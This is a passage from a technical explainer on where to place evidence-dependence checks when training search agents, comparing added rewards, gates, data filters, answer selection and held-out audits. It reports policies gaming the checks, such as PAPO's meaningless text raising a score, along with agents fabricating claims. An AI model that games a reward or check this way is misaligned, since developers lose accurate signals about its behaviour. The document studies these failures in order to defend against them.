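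The labels record which regions two large judges depended on, and the smaller trained model may depend on different ones. An example gets no label if no region affected both judges strongly enough, and the unlabeled examples may include those a model can answer without looking closely. The experiments used the labels to teach models where to look, and didn't use the predictions as a reward.

A predictor that read only the text would have to guess whether the policy used the page, as an ordinary PRM does. Search-G1's predictors have more information than that, but they stayed accurate only with regular retraining. A developer should therefore expect to keep running some fresh interventions, even if far fewer than one per step.

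### Five places for a check

The same check can cost more or less, and be easier or harder to game, depending on where the developer uses it.

| Place | When the developer pays | Exposure to gaming | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward | Every training attempt | High, because every increase in the score pays | Some of the pressure towards right answers |
| Gate | Every training attempt, or only those with right answers | High near the threshold, low above it | Right answers that fail the check by mistake |
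| Filter on training data | Once per example | Low, because the examples are fixed | Rejected examples, and any influence over later training |
| Choice among finished answers | Every question a user asks | Low, unless the policy later trains on the chosen answers | Speed, and any improvement in the policy itself |
| Audit outside training | A sample of questions from time to time | Lowest | Any direct correction of the faults it finds |

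Adding the check's score to the reward gives the policy the most detailed feedback, because even a small improvement raises the reward slightly. It also rewards the policy for raising the score in ways the developer did not intend, as happened with PAPO's meaningless text. Giving the score less weight reduces that danger, but the policy can then get a higher total reward by ignoring the check whenever that makes a right answer more likely.

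A gate can take less compute, because wrong answers earn no credit and don't need checking. If three of the eight attempts are right, testing every step in those three takes 54 passes instead of 144. MedAgent-R1 can't skip the wrong answers, because it also adds the support score to the reward for every attempt. Its combination of gate and support score worked well against fabricated claims, but a gate on dependence would be stricter. The assistant that correctly dates the Moon landing to 1969 would fail, since removing the page hardly changes its answer. The gate would have to exempt facts the model can already state without the source, which would require testing for those facts too.

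Filtering worked examples is the simplest option to budget for. Chen and colleagues started from 50,000 questions to get their 38,000 worked examples. The policy can't adapt to a filter during training, but it will learn any bad habit the filter lets through. The filter's effect also may not last. Chen and colleagues' outcome-only agent started from the same filtered examples but ended up covering less of the evidence that physicians expected than the untrained Qwen model did with ordinary retrieval.

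Using the checks to choose among finished answers moves their computation from training to use. Testing every step of eight answers would take 144 passes per user question, on top of writing the answers. Using a support check to pick the best two and running the interventions only on those would take 36. The right answer also isn't known when a user asks a question, so the developer can use scores such as SelfCite's, which measure the written sentence, but not those of IG-Search or LOTAPO. The policy doesn't learn from the selection, but choosing the top scorer from a large set still favours answers that happen to score well because of a weakness in the check.

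An audit can take the least work in total because it needs only enough questions to estimate a rate. It can therefore use tests that take a lot of work per question, such as replaying whole searches, changing facts in several ways, or having people read the results.

### Keeping one check out of training

Once a policy trains on a score, a higher score may mean better behaviour or just better exploitation of the check. A check that the policy never trains on can help tell these apart. Chen and colleagues used a separate judge in this way to measure fabrication, and confirmed its results with another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test with unrelated search results, also kept out of the reward, is more convincing evidence that the agent used what it read than another high support score would have been.

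The developer also has to report the audit separately. When the same team averaged five ratings of answer quality, each out of 5, outcome training appeared to help because the average rose from 3.42 to 3.65. But the rating for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, a decline the average masked because correctness, relevance and consistency improved.

Khan and Bhuyan argue that finding a fault in a citation doesn't fix it, so they want the planting test in the reward.

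*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* reports an audit in which the researchers edited the evidence in six ways after training, with 300 pairs of original and edited questions for each. The edits did not affect the reward. The agent responded correctly to 69.4% of the edits that changed what the evidence supported, compared with 63.8% for an agent that had the same access to replays but used them without the correction. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the benchmark score. But the agent did worst on changes of scope, at 62.3%. When the evidence changed from "none of the six sensors passed calibration" to "not all of the six sensors passed", it concluded that some had passed, which doesn't follow. The researchers point out that nothing in the reward directly taught this distinction, and the finished agent still had the weakness when the audit found it.

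A developer can respond to such a fault without using the audit as a reward. Adding training questions about "none" and "not all" would address the sensor mistake, and the developer could then use new edits with different wording to check whether the agent had learned the distinction. For citations, the developer could reward the effect of removing a page and keep the planting test as the audit. If a policy inflated its removal score by copying phrases from the page, there would be no particular reason to expect it to do better when planted words appeared somewhere else.

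Khan and Bhuyan suggest that their planting test takes little enough compute to use for both training and measurement. That may be true, but a policy trained on the test could pass it just by ignoring stray fragments, so it would no longer work as an independent test. Repeatedly choosing between trained models by their audit results causes a milder version of this problem, so a team that runs frequent audits needs to set aside some questions and edits for a final test.
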